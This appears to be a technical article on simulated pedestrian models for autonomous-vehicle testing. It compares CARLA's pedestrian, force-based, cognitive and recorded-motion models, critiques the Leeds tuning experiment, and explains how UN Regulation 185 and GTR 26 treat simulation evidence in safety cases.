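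For the fourth step, a grid of speeds and TTAs is the simplest choice. A search finds dangerous cases sooner, but it needs a limit on how strangely the simulated people may behave. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) varied the random elements around a vehicle approaching a crosswalk to find the most likely collision. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposed taking scenarios from simulated city traffic. The simulated vehicles follow a social force model with added forces for the priority rules at junctions without traffic lights. Ordinary traffic gives a more representative set of scenarios than a search, but few of them are close calls.

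People differ from each other, and the same person doesn't always make the same decision. In the Leeds experiment, Wang and colleagues covered both kinds of variation by drawing five simulated people for each TTA and running each one four times. With a force model, the engineer can draw desired speeds, gap thresholds and repulsion strengths from the fitted groups and add noise to the decision to cross.

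Twenty runs per condition will reveal large differences but not rare events. If an AV has no collisions in 80 independent runs, its true collision rate could be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Repeated runs of the same simulated person are not fully independent, so the uncertainty is larger than this. When comparing two versions of the software, the engineer should test both with the same simulated people and the same random seeds.

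### CARLA's built-in pedestrian

Many tests use the pedestrian that comes with CARLA because it is already connected to the simulator. This pedestrian is not a social force model. CARLA's *Navigation.cpp* passes all pedestrians to Detour, an open-source library for moving crowds of characters. Detour tries out a set of velocities and scores each one, rather than adding up forces. According to a post on the Unreal Engine forum, *Crowd Manager Avoidance Config*, the score depends on whether the velocity follows the planned path, continues the current movement, goes sideways or leads to a collision.

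The simulated pedestrian's default top speed is 1.47 m/s, close to the average in Helbing and Molnár's model. The acceleration limit is 160 m/s², so the pedestrian reaches full speed within a hundredth of a second. This gives no warning to an AV that predicts crossings from the way people start to move.

The program represents each car in the crowd simulation as a box, enlarged by 0.8 m on each side and by 1 m at the front. According to CARLA's *WalkerNavigation.cpp*, the crowd simulation receives each car's position and outline but not its speed. The simulated pedestrians therefore cannot estimate a TTA or distinguish a parked car from one that is about to hit them.

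The current code gives this pedestrian one decision rule, although Wang and colleagues describe it as having no decision-making at all. In CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp*, the pedestrian waits to step onto a crossing until no vehicle is within 6 m in the direction of the crossing. A car at 30 km/h covers 6 m in 0.72 s, but the pedestrian needs 2.4 s to cross a lane 3.5 m wide, so someone who sets off when the car is 7 m away cannot get across first. The same rule can keep a pedestrian waiting for a car that has stopped close to the crossing to let them cross.

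By default, CARLA sets the probability that a pedestrian may walk on the road to zero, which keeps everyone off the roadway except at crossings. It has functions for changing this probability and for fixing the random seed before a test. Wang and colleagues also found that they could not always start the pedestrian where they wanted, because it can start only at the nearest point in the simulator's navigation network.

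### A behaviour tree that controls the forces

An engineer who wants a particular behaviour, such as crossing on red, needs more control than CARLA's pedestrian offers. Larter, Queiroz and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior*, built a force-based tool for this purpose. It has three layers:

- The top layer picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting at the crossing or entering it.
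- The middle layer turns the manoeuvre into a temporary destination, a direction and a desired speed.
- The bottom layer is a social force model that moves the pedestrian.

The top layer uses a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions that the program works through at every time step. In a simple tree for a signalled crossing, the first branch sends the pedestrian across if the light is green. Otherwise, the program moves to the next branch, which makes the pedestrian wait. A state machine can do the same, but an engineer can replace one branch of a tree without changing the rest. Larter and colleagues supply three interchangeable branches for entering a crossing. The cautious pedestrian waits for green, the second also goes on yellow if there is time, and the boldest ignores the signal unless a vehicle makes crossing dangerous.

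The model runs in GeoScenario Server, a program for writing and running traffic scenarios that has an experimental link to the CARLA driving simulator. The team tested the model on drone recordings from two sites in Ontario, a junction with traffic lights and a single crossing without them. In each run, they replaced one recorded person with a simulated one and replayed everyone else as recorded.

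| Recordings | Runs | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, whole journeys | 198 | 2.23 m |
| Junction, journeys split into sections | 527 | 1.55 m |
| Single crossing | 1,017 | 1.36 m |

A baseline that moved pedestrians at constant speed between hand-picked points had an error of 5.45 m for whole journeys at the junction. The simulated pedestrians chose the same crossing as the real ones in all 253 cases, and matched them on whether to wait or start crossing on red or yellow in 145 of 148 cases (98%).

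These figures show that the model can imitate a given person, but they don't test prediction, because the team searched by hand for the parameters that best matched each pedestrian and gave the model that person's final position and average speed. The 98% also leaves out whether people step out in front of an approaching car when there is no signal, the decision that matters most in many AV tests. People made that decision at the single crossing, but the team scored only their paths there.

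### Pedestrians designed to cause collisions

The tool also has a setting that forces a collision. The simulated pedestrian keeps adjusting their speed to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the vehicle, so the engineer does not have to adjust the timing by hand whenever the car's speed changes. Scenic, a language for describing test scenarios, includes a similar script for CARLA. But if the car slows down to let the pedestrian cross, the pedestrian slows down too, which is the reverse of how a human would react. The setting can show how well an AV brakes in an emergency, but not whether it communicates its intentions clearly.

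*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (2023) used trial and error to train a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. It argued that most models represent ordinary behaviour and so miss the extreme cases in which an AV is likely to fail.

Muktadir and Whitehead's 2022 jaywalker model uses social forces inside six states: initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival and finished. It resembles the five-state pedestrian model of Yang and colleagues, with two additions that are hard for a car to handle. A frozen pedestrian stops in the road for a while, as someone might after dropping something. In the survival state, a pedestrian close to being hit retreats towards the kerb. The model has four risk levels, ranging from a cautious pedestrian to one who never waits. In one trial, some jaywalkers walked up to 20 m to complete a 12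 m crossing because they turned back on the way.

All these simulated pedestrians are useful for testing whether an AV can fail. Wang and colleagues asked whether they are also suitable for improving the AV.

### Two pedestrians and two controllers

The first part of the Leeds experiment compared CARLA's pedestrian with the cognitive model COMMOTIONS. Yang and colleagues had varied only the car's controller, but the Leeds team also varied the pedestrian, running each one against both CARLA's controller and Autoware. CARLA's controller follows its lane and makes an emergency stop when something is too close, but it has no behaviour for giving way. According to Autoware's documentation, the car stops before a crosswalk whenever someone is on it, moving or not.

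Each combination of pedestrian and controller had 20 runs at each of the four TTAs, from 6 to 18 s.

| Outcome | CARLA's pedestrian | COMMOTIONS pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Several, mostly at 10 to 14 s | None |
| Crossing before the car | No clear trend; common even at 6 s with CARLA's controller | About 10% at 6 s, nearly 100% at 18 s |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s², CARLA's controller | Over 80% of runs at 6 s | Under 20% at every TTA |
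| PET | Widely spread; several below 1.5 s at a TTA of 14 s | Almost never below 1.5 s |

Autoware rarely braked hard with the COMMOTIONS pedestrians, who changed speed in response to the car. Most of CARLA's pedestrians walked in a straight line whatever the car did.

Nobody recorded real people at this crossing, so the evidence that COMMOTIONS was the more realistic of the two is indirect. In COMMOTIONS, the share of pedestrians who crossed first rose with TTA, as it did in earlier studies of people.

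The collisions at 10 to 14 s are odd. The pedestrian started 4 m from the centre of the car's lane, which takes 2.7 s to walk at CARLA's default top speed for pedestrians. A pedestrian who set off at once would have crossed long before the car arrived. In these runs the pedestrian must have started late, walked slowly or stopped on the way, and the article does not explain which. A tester who sees this pattern should replay individual runs before blaming the car, since the cause may be a fault in the set-up.

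### Tuning the brakes on three sets of pedestrians

In the second part, the team used simulated pedestrians to improve CARLA's controller. They left out Autoware because CARLA's controller could run large batches of simulations automatically.

To find dangerous encounters, they first drew 100 simulated people from COMMOTIONS and searched for the TTA between 6 and 18 s that gave each person the lowest PET. They used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the PET at every TTA from the runs so far and uses the estimates to choose the next TTA. Each person had 60 runs, the first 15 at random TTAs. Only eight of the 100 people ever had a PET below 1.5 s, mostly at TTAs between 6 and 10 s, and even they did not do so every time.

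The team then tuned one parameter, the braking distance, which is how close an obstacle has to be before the car makes an emergency stop. The program tried values between 4 and 25 m and rejected any that led to a PET below 1.5 s or to braking harder than 2.5 m/s² in any encounter. Among the rest, it chose the value that delayed the car least compared with an empty road. A car braking at 2.5 m/s² needs 13.9 m to stop from 30 km/h.

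They did this separately with three sets of pedestrians:

- the eight risky COMMOTIONS people, at their most dangerous TTAs;
- eight COMMOTIONS people chosen at random, at random TTAs;
- eight jaywalkers at the model's default risk level, also at random TTAs.

Finally, they tested the untuned car and the three tuned cars on the 100 COMMOTIONS people, each at the TTA the search had found.

| Braking distance | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
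|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on risky COMMOTIONS people | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random COMMOTIONS people | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the risky human-like pedestrians produced the best compromise. The car tuned on them kept every PET above 1.5 s and rarely braked hard. The car tuned on the jaywalkers was also safe, but it braked too early because the program had to set a much larger braking distance to cope with them.

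The clearest drawback of tuning on jaywalkers is the hard braking, where the difference between 38 and 17 runs in 100 is too large to put down to chance. The difference in delay is small in practice. A full stop from 30 km/h at 2.5 m/s² adds a delay of at least 1.7 s, so an average delay of 0.25 s allows for at most 15 full stops in 100 encounters, and 0.05 s for at most three.

The doubling of the mean PET may overstate the benefit of tuning. The search picked each person's TTA because it had produced an unusually low PET with the untuned car, and the same person at the same TTA often behaves more safely the next time. The article does not say whether the first row of the table contains the search's own results. If it does, the mean PET would have risen on a second run even with the untuned car. All three tuned cars roughly doubled the mean, which fits this explanation. The team could check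 by running the untuned car again on the same 100 encounters with new random numbers.

The comparison between risky and random people is also uneven. The eight risky encounters are among the 100 in the final test, so the car tuned on them had already been tuned on the most dangerous test cases, while the other two cars had not. This gives it an advantage in the lowest PET, the only column in which it clearly beat the car tuned on random people. Eight encounters are also very few for tuning. The tuning allowed no hard braking in those eight, yet the car braked hard in 17 of the 100.

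### What the jaywalker result means for force models

The jaywalker moves by social forces, but its creators built it to be hostile, and its states rather than its forces make it freeze and turn back. The experiment shows that a deliberately difficult pedestrian can make a car over-cautious. It cannot show that force-based pedestrians in general are unsuitable for tuning, because it included none that behaves normally, such as the one with a decision layer by Prédhumeau and colleagues.

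The final test also favoured the cars tuned on COMMOTIONS, because COMMOTIONS generated all 100 simulated people in it. Real pedestrians do sometimes stop in the road or turn back, and the car tuned on jaywalkers might handle them better. A fairer test would run every car against every pedestrian model, then against real people in a connected simulator like the one Markkula and colleagues used to validate COMMOTIONS.

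All the results come from one zebra crossing with one pedestrian, one approach speed, one controller and one tuned parameter. That controller could only make emergency stops. One that could also slow down gently might have avoided the jaywalkers without braking hard.

### False passes and false fails

An unrealistic pedestrian model can cause a false pass, in which the AV does well in the test although it would endanger real people, or a false fail, in which the AV does badly because the simulated pedestrian did something that real people don't do.

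Suppose an AV travels at 30 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s², starting half a second after someone enters its lane. It needs 10 m to stop, so it will hit a person who steps out less than 1.2 s ahead of it and is still in the lane when it arrives. If the simulated pedestrian accepts only gaps of 4 s or more, they always finish crossing before the car arrives. The AV therefore passes every run, and the tests don't reveal the half-second delay.

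Suppose the simulated pedestrian steps out when the car is 4 m away. Even a car that brakes instantly at 8 m/s² needs 4.3 m to stop. The AV fails the test, as would any other car at that speed. An engineer can find such cases by calculating whether perfect braking would have prevented the collision. The pedestrian is not always at fault in these cases, because a careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing someone at the kerb.

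Both errors occurred in the experiments. Crosato and colleagues' cautious pedestrian always gave way, which hid how aggressively the car had learned to drive. CARLA's pedestrian may have caused false fails in Leeds. False fails also do harm later if the engineer responds by making the car brake earlier and earlier, until it drives like the one tuned on jaywalkers.

### How accurate does the pedestrian have to be?

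No model reproduces everything that people do, so an engineer has to know which errors matter. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, propose judging a model by its purpose of helping to achieve safe, efficient and satisfying interaction between a person and a machine. The more an aspect of human behaviour affects the success of the interaction, the more accurately the model has to represent it.

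They illustrate this with two driving situations. When cars follow each other in a lane, a simple model is often enough, provided that its drivers sometimes react late or brake too hard, as people do. If they never make these mistakes, the AV meets only well-behaved drivers and may not become defensive enough. Merging and changing lanes require much more of the model, because drivers signal what they intend and respond to each other's signals.

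An engineer with limited time for calibration should spend it on the pedestrian's gap threshold rather than their relaxation time, because a 20% error in the threshold can change whether they cross in front of the car. A pedestrian whose threshold is 2.4 s instead of 3.0 s will step out in front of a car 2.7 s away, when they would otherwise have waited. The same percentage error in relaxation time, 0.4 s instead of 0.5 s, gets them to the far side only 0.1 s sooner.

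Simple arithmetic shows what matters in this example, but in a busier scene it may not be obvious. Markkula and Dogar therefore treat what matters as a research question in its own right. One method they suggest is ablation, which means removing one ability from the model at a time to see which removal changes the outcome most. For instance, an engineer could switch off the pedestrian's response to braking and rerun the whole test. If the AV's score stays the same, either the response doesn't matter in those scenarios or none of them triggered it.

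They also warn that a learned model may reproduce recorded behaviour very well on average without showing which parts of that behaviour determine how an encounter turns out. Until researchers have identified those parts, nobody can tell whether the model reproduces them accurately.

They offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they set no numerical standard. The Leeds experiment, which they both co-authored, only partly resolves the question because it replaced the whole pedestrian model at once. It shows that the model matters, but not which of the model's abilities made the difference.

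### Replaying recorded human motion

Another way to make pedestrians realistic is to copy the body movements of real people. In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) collected about 30,000 recordings of human movement from motion-capture studios and videos. They searched the recordings' descriptions for words related to walking, checked the remaining clips by eye and kept 4,730, which they transferred to CARLA's pedestrian figures.

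The benchmark has 110 routes, with 30 vehicles and 30 pedestrians in each scenario. Twenty of these pedestrians behave in varied ways, and the other ten serve as background. A pedestrian stands at the roadside, perhaps gesturing or looking around, until the AV comes near. Then the simulator plays a clip in which the person crosses, starts to cross or stays off the road.

The team tested three driving systems that turn sensor data directly into driving. They ran two more versions of the test with one of them, InterFuser.

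| System and test | Collisions per km | Average risk of serious injury | Share of braking with nobody crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not measured |
| InterFuser, nobody crosses | 0.16 | 8.40% | 64% |
| InterFuser, everyone crosses from the left | 8.35 | 12.19% | 9% |

On CARLA's standard benchmark, all three systems had few or no collisions per kilometre. With the recorded movements, TransFuser had one collision every 135 m. InterFuser's main fault was that it kept predicting that pedestrians would walk from right to left, even when they came from the left. Tests with the recorded movements are most useful for finding specific faults like this one, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in InterFuser's training data.

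The collision rates are much weaker evidence about real streets. HABIT's pedestrians reroute around walls and parked vehicles, but the simulator lets them walk into moving ones. Once a crossing clip starts, the pedestrian doesn't wait for the car or run from it. Most of the clips also come from recordings of everyday activities unrelated to traffic. The pedestrians' arm and leg movements are human, but a trigger in the program determines when they cross. Some of the collisions are therefore probably false fails.

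The injury figures need care too. The team estimated the risk from the speed of impact *v*, in m/s:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288*v*))

The risks for the three systems correspond to impacts at roughly 13 to 16 km/h. The formula gives a risk of 4% even at zero speed, so it overstates the danger of the slowest impacts.

The share of braking that was needless rose from 33% to 64% partly because the car has fewer good reasons to brake when nobody crosses. That share would rise even if the car braked needlessly no more often, so needless stops per kilometre would be a better measure. The team did observe a real fault of this kind, though, when InterFuser waited 12 seconds for a person who was standing still.

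HABIT and the force models have opposite strengths. A force model with a decision layer reacts to the car, but it produces only a moving point, so CARLA has to supply the animated body that the cameras see. Recorded motion suits tests of whether an AV recognises an unusual posture or gesture, while tests of who goes first need a pedestrian who reacts. A simulator could combine the two by using the force model to set the path and speed and then selecting a recorded movement to match, so that a pedestrian who decides to wait also looks like someone waiting.

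## Using the results as safety evidence for approval

A developer can use simulated pedestrians to look for faults in an AV without convincing anyone else, but an authority deciding whether the vehicle may go on sale needs evidence that the simulation is credible. In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), which both require manufacturers to provide this evidence.

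### One safety case, two legal routes

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement between countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. An approval authority must accept the manufacturer's evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. GTR 26 comes under a 1998 agreement and does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own rules. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, each country in that agreement should begin this process after the vote and give written notice if it decides it cannot adopt the text. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents, gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments.

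Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer makes claims, such as "the vehicle gives way to pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights", and supports each with evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and that regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report significant safety events.

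Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). A manufacturer that wants to use a minimum PET of 1.5 s as a criterion should therefore expect to defend that number.

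### Regulation 185 is not yet in force

Despite the June vote, Regulation 185 is still a draft in early December 2026, although manufacturers are already preparing for it. Member countries have six months from the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day in late January 2027. It will not bind countries that object.

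News reports gave different dates for when the UN's global rules on self-driving cars would apply. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) correctly gave January 2027, while Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), published on 8 July, gave an expected date about a month later.

A separate guidance document will explain how to interpret both texts without adding requirements. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

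### What makes a simulation credible

Regulators use the term "toolchain" for the programs and models that together produce a simulated test. For a test at a pedestrian crossing, the toolchain includes the virtual street, the simulated sensors, the model of the car's brakes and the pedestrian model.

A paragraph added to the GTR shortly before the vote, numbered 5.2.1.8.1 in the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The engineer Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists further duties from the earlier draft. Manufacturers have to state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of realism, but it required the quality of the simulation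 to be in proportion to the risk. London's employer, rFpro, has a commercial interest because it sells simulation software, but his list agrees with the other descriptions of the draft.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that regulators may also ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that under the draft guidance, an assessor can request variations on the manufacturer's scenarios, such as different starting conditions, as long as the toolchain can handle them. An assessor could therefore ask a manufacturer that tuned its pedestrian model to one approach speed to test it at another.

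The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, supported the GTR but considered the draft's credibility rules too prescriptive, because they extend to the qualifications of individual simulation staff. It also complained that the rules give no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer cannot know when it has done enough.

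The second objection is the more serious one for pedestrian models. An authority could set a limit on path error, but a model can meet that limit even if its simulated pedestrians walk into cars. Without a limit, two authorities could look at the same evidence and disagree. UN working groups have begun to deal with this. A workshop on applying the rules uniformly first met in October 2026, and the European Commission has listed generating evidence among the subjects that need more work.

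The EU's 2022 rules for automated driving, available on EUR-Lex, already include criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains.

### Where simulated people fit into the rules

The GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the credibility provisions refer to toolchains and test environments as a whole and do not separately mention models of pedestrians or drivers. Because a summary can omit details, a manufacturer should check section 5.2 of the GTR itself.

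A European Commission proposal for the guidance, written in April 2026 to explain paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.4, does cover other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposal, which says that representative tests should capture a sufficiently broad range of real behaviours and characteristics relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants, which suggests that its drafters had human participants in mind. If human participants must vary, it would make little sense to accept an identical pedestrian in 10,000 simulated runs, but this is an inference from the proposal.

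Other documents specify a simulated person's appearance in more detail than their behaviour. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a protocol from the European safety-rating programme, requires virtual targets to have the same dimensions as the physical ones. London mentions pedestrians as objects in the scene whose materials have to reflect light correctly. Both requirements matter for the sensors, but a simulated pedestrian could meet them and still behave unrealistically.

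The safest reading is that the duty to document scope and limitations also covers the pedestrian model, because the toolchain generates the pedestrian's decisions in a closed-loop test. A manufacturer that documents its camera model in detail but omits its pedestrian model has not described the limitations of the whole toolchain.

### Qualifying the test environment

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published on 7 October 2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for assessing virtual test environments. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard qualifies an environment at three levels: its performance, the process by which its developers built it, and the way testers use it. The article gives no detailed criteria, but a crossing test can illustrate the difference. Performance concerns whether simulated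 results match real ones. The development process includes, for example, whether the team records every software change and repeats its checks afterwards. Usage matters when a team has checked an environment at 30 km/h but runs it at 50 km/h, because even an excellent environment may give worthless results at a speed at which it hasn't been checked.

ISO (2026) can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's own requirements. Its published scope covers both closed-loop and open-loop environments but excludes the validation of individual simulation models, giving sensor and vehicle-dynamics models as examples. A pedestrian model is also an individual model, so a manufacturer should assume that the exclusion applies to it. Qualifying the environment therefore does not prove that the simulated people behave realistically, and the manufacturer has to provide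 that evidence separately.

### An evidence file for one pedestrian model

A manufacturer might use a force-based pedestrian model with a gap threshold to support the claim that its AV gives way safely at crossings without traffic lights. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) offers a pattern for documenting the pedestrian model. It describes a handbook that demonstrates the credibility of one sensor model, with similar documents expected for every other element of the toolchain.

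The table separates the requirements from what a careful engineer would add. All the test figures in the example are invented.

| Part of the file | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Range of use and known gaps | The GTR requires scope and limitations for each toolchain |
| Assumptions, uncertainty and numerical error | Required, by London's account of the draft |
| Comparison with track tests | The draft requires an explanation of differences between simulated and real results |
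| Variety of pedestrians | Inferred from a proposal for the guidance, which is not binding |
| Calibration data and held-out checks | Inferred: without them nobody can estimate the model's error |
| Runs with a second pedestrian model | Inferred from experiments in which the choice of model changed the result |

**Range of use.** The model represents one adult crossing a two-lane street in dry weather and daylight, with a single automated vehicle (AV) approaching at 20 to 40 km/h. The simulation therefore supports the claim only up to 40 km/h, although the AV's operational design domain includes streets with a 50 km/h limit. The file records the software version, the time step and the random seeds. To estimate the numerical error, the team halves the time step and repeats the test. The share of encounters with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 s changes from 1.0% to 1.1%, a difference small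 enough to ignore.

The team calibrated the model on 600 encounters filmed at three crossings. The file gives the cars' speeds, the position error of the recordings, and the fitted gap thresholds for cautious, average and bold pedestrians. It also lists other parameter sets that fit the data about equally well, with the AV test results for each.

The team held out 150 encounters at a fourth crossing from fitting. Real pedestrians went first in 40% of them and simulated pedestrians in 46%. With 150 encounters, the real share is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the difference could be due to chance, but the model's error could also be as large as 14 points. The team therefore reports the range instead of writing that the model "matches" the recordings. It also checks behaviours that matter for a yielding car, such as whether people start sooner when the car stops further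 away.

None of the 150 real pedestrians had to jump back from a car, so these checks do not cover emergencies.

**A second pedestrian model.** The team repeats the AV test with the cognitive model COMMOTIONS. If the second model were another force model fitted to the same recordings, it might share the first one's errors. Each model meets the AV in 2,000 encounters:

| Result | Force-based pedestrian | COMMOTIONS pedestrian |
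|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |
| PET below 1.5 s | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s² | 6% | 9% |

The manufacturer had decided before the test that no more than 2% of encounters should have a PET below 1.5 s. The AV meets this limit with one pedestrian model and exceeds it with the other, so whether it passes depends on which model is more realistic. Averaging the two results to get 2% would hide this disagreement. The team has to find out why the results differ, for example by replaying the encounters with the shortest PETs, and collect more recordings of the behaviour responsible. Until then, the file should give the worse figure.

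After 2,000 independent encounters without a collision, the true collision rate with that simulated pedestrian could still be 0.15%, or about one in 670. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million encounters without a collision. More runs would reduce statistical uncertainty, but they would not correct for a simulated pedestrian who is more careful than real people.

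If the AV hit someone, the file would have to include an explanation of whether the AV could have avoided the collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft GTR forbids automated vehicles from causing collisions but makes no allowance for stopping distances or unpredictable people. The authority can start with a calculation of what perfect braking would have achieved and an account of how the AV behaved before the pedestrian stepped out.

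On a test track, a dummy moves along the same path as a simulated pedestrian while the real AV approaches at 30 km/h. In simulation, the AV stops 3.1 m from the pedestrian. On the track, it travels 0.7 m farther before stopping. An extra delay of 0.08 s in the real brakes would explain the difference, and the team can check this by measuring the delay. This comparison tests the models of the car and its sensors, but it cannot validate the simulated pedestrian's decisions because the dummy follows a preset path.

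The team checks the simulated pedestrian's starting times by asking volunteers to stand behind a barrier and press a button when they would start to cross in front of the approaching AV. Because the volunteers are in no danger, they may be bolder than they would be on a street, so a good match with their answers is weaker evidence than a good match with the held-out recordings.

The model leaves out children, groups and people who look at their phones, as well as rain and darkness. Its pedestrians never step out from behind a parked van. For each gap, the file should name other evidence or a restriction on where the AV may drive. Some gaps don't require a better pedestrian model. For example, a track test with a dummy can show whether the AV stops in time when someone steps out from behind a van. The gap for groups concerns behaviour, so the manufacturer needs recordings of how groups decide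 to cross or a model of it that has passed its own checks.

Some uncertainty will remain when the AV goes on sale. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's 2022 rules leave it unresolved at approval and continue the experiment on public roads, with the public as its subjects. Regulation 185 also relies on monitoring after approval, so the criticism applies to it too. Monitoring can at least improve the pedestrian model if the manufacturer compares the encounters its vehicles record with the model's predictions and updates the file when they differ.

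Near misses are useful for this because they are more common than collisions. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 dataset. Time to collision distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result supports monitoring such measures in general, but a manufacturer would need to check that they work for pedestrians at crossings.

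### A driver as traffic and a driver as a yardstick

Engineers can use models of human drivers in the safety case in two ways. A model can control a car near the AV, as the drivers described earlier do. It can also serve as a reference driver, which takes the AV's place so that the engineer can compare how the two handle the same situation.

The comparison matters because an automated vehicle has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not define this driver or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. A proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination, as long as they explain their choice. It does not favour any of these approaches. Two manufacturers could therefore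 measure their vehicles against different drivers, so an authority should check the benchmark as carefully as the result.

Waymo has a reference driver called ReD. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company compared this virtual human driver to a crash-test dummy for behaviour. A reference driver gives engineers a standard response to compare with the AV's, much as a dummy gives them a standard body on which to measure an impact.

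To compare an AV with the reference driver, suppose a pedestrian steps out 12.5 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, so the car would reach them in 1.5 s without braking. If the reference driver reacts after 1.0 s and brakes at 7 m/s², they need 13.3 m to stop and hit the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. An AV that brakes equally hard after 0.5 s stops 3.4 m short of the pedestrian.

The same driver model would be a poor choice for all the surrounding traffic. Suppose the AV and a car 10 m behind it are both travelling at 30 km/h when the AV brakes at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts after 1.0 s and brakes equally hard stops 1.7 m behind the AV. A distracted driver who takes 2.0 s to react hits the AV before braking. If careful reference drivers control every other car in the simulation, the AV never encounters a distracted driver. Conversely, a typical mixture of drivers would be a poor benchmark,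 because an AV could look safe by outperforming people who were not paying attention.

Comparing the AV with a reference driver still requires a realistic pedestrian. When the pedestrian follows a script, the AV and the reference driver face the same event. A reactive pedestrian may wait for one and cross in front of the other, because the two cars slow down differently. This is closer to a real street, but an error in how the pedestrian responds to braking can favour one driver. The manufacturer should run the comparison with both pedestrian models from the evidence file, and claim that the AV is better than the reference driver only if it performs better with both.
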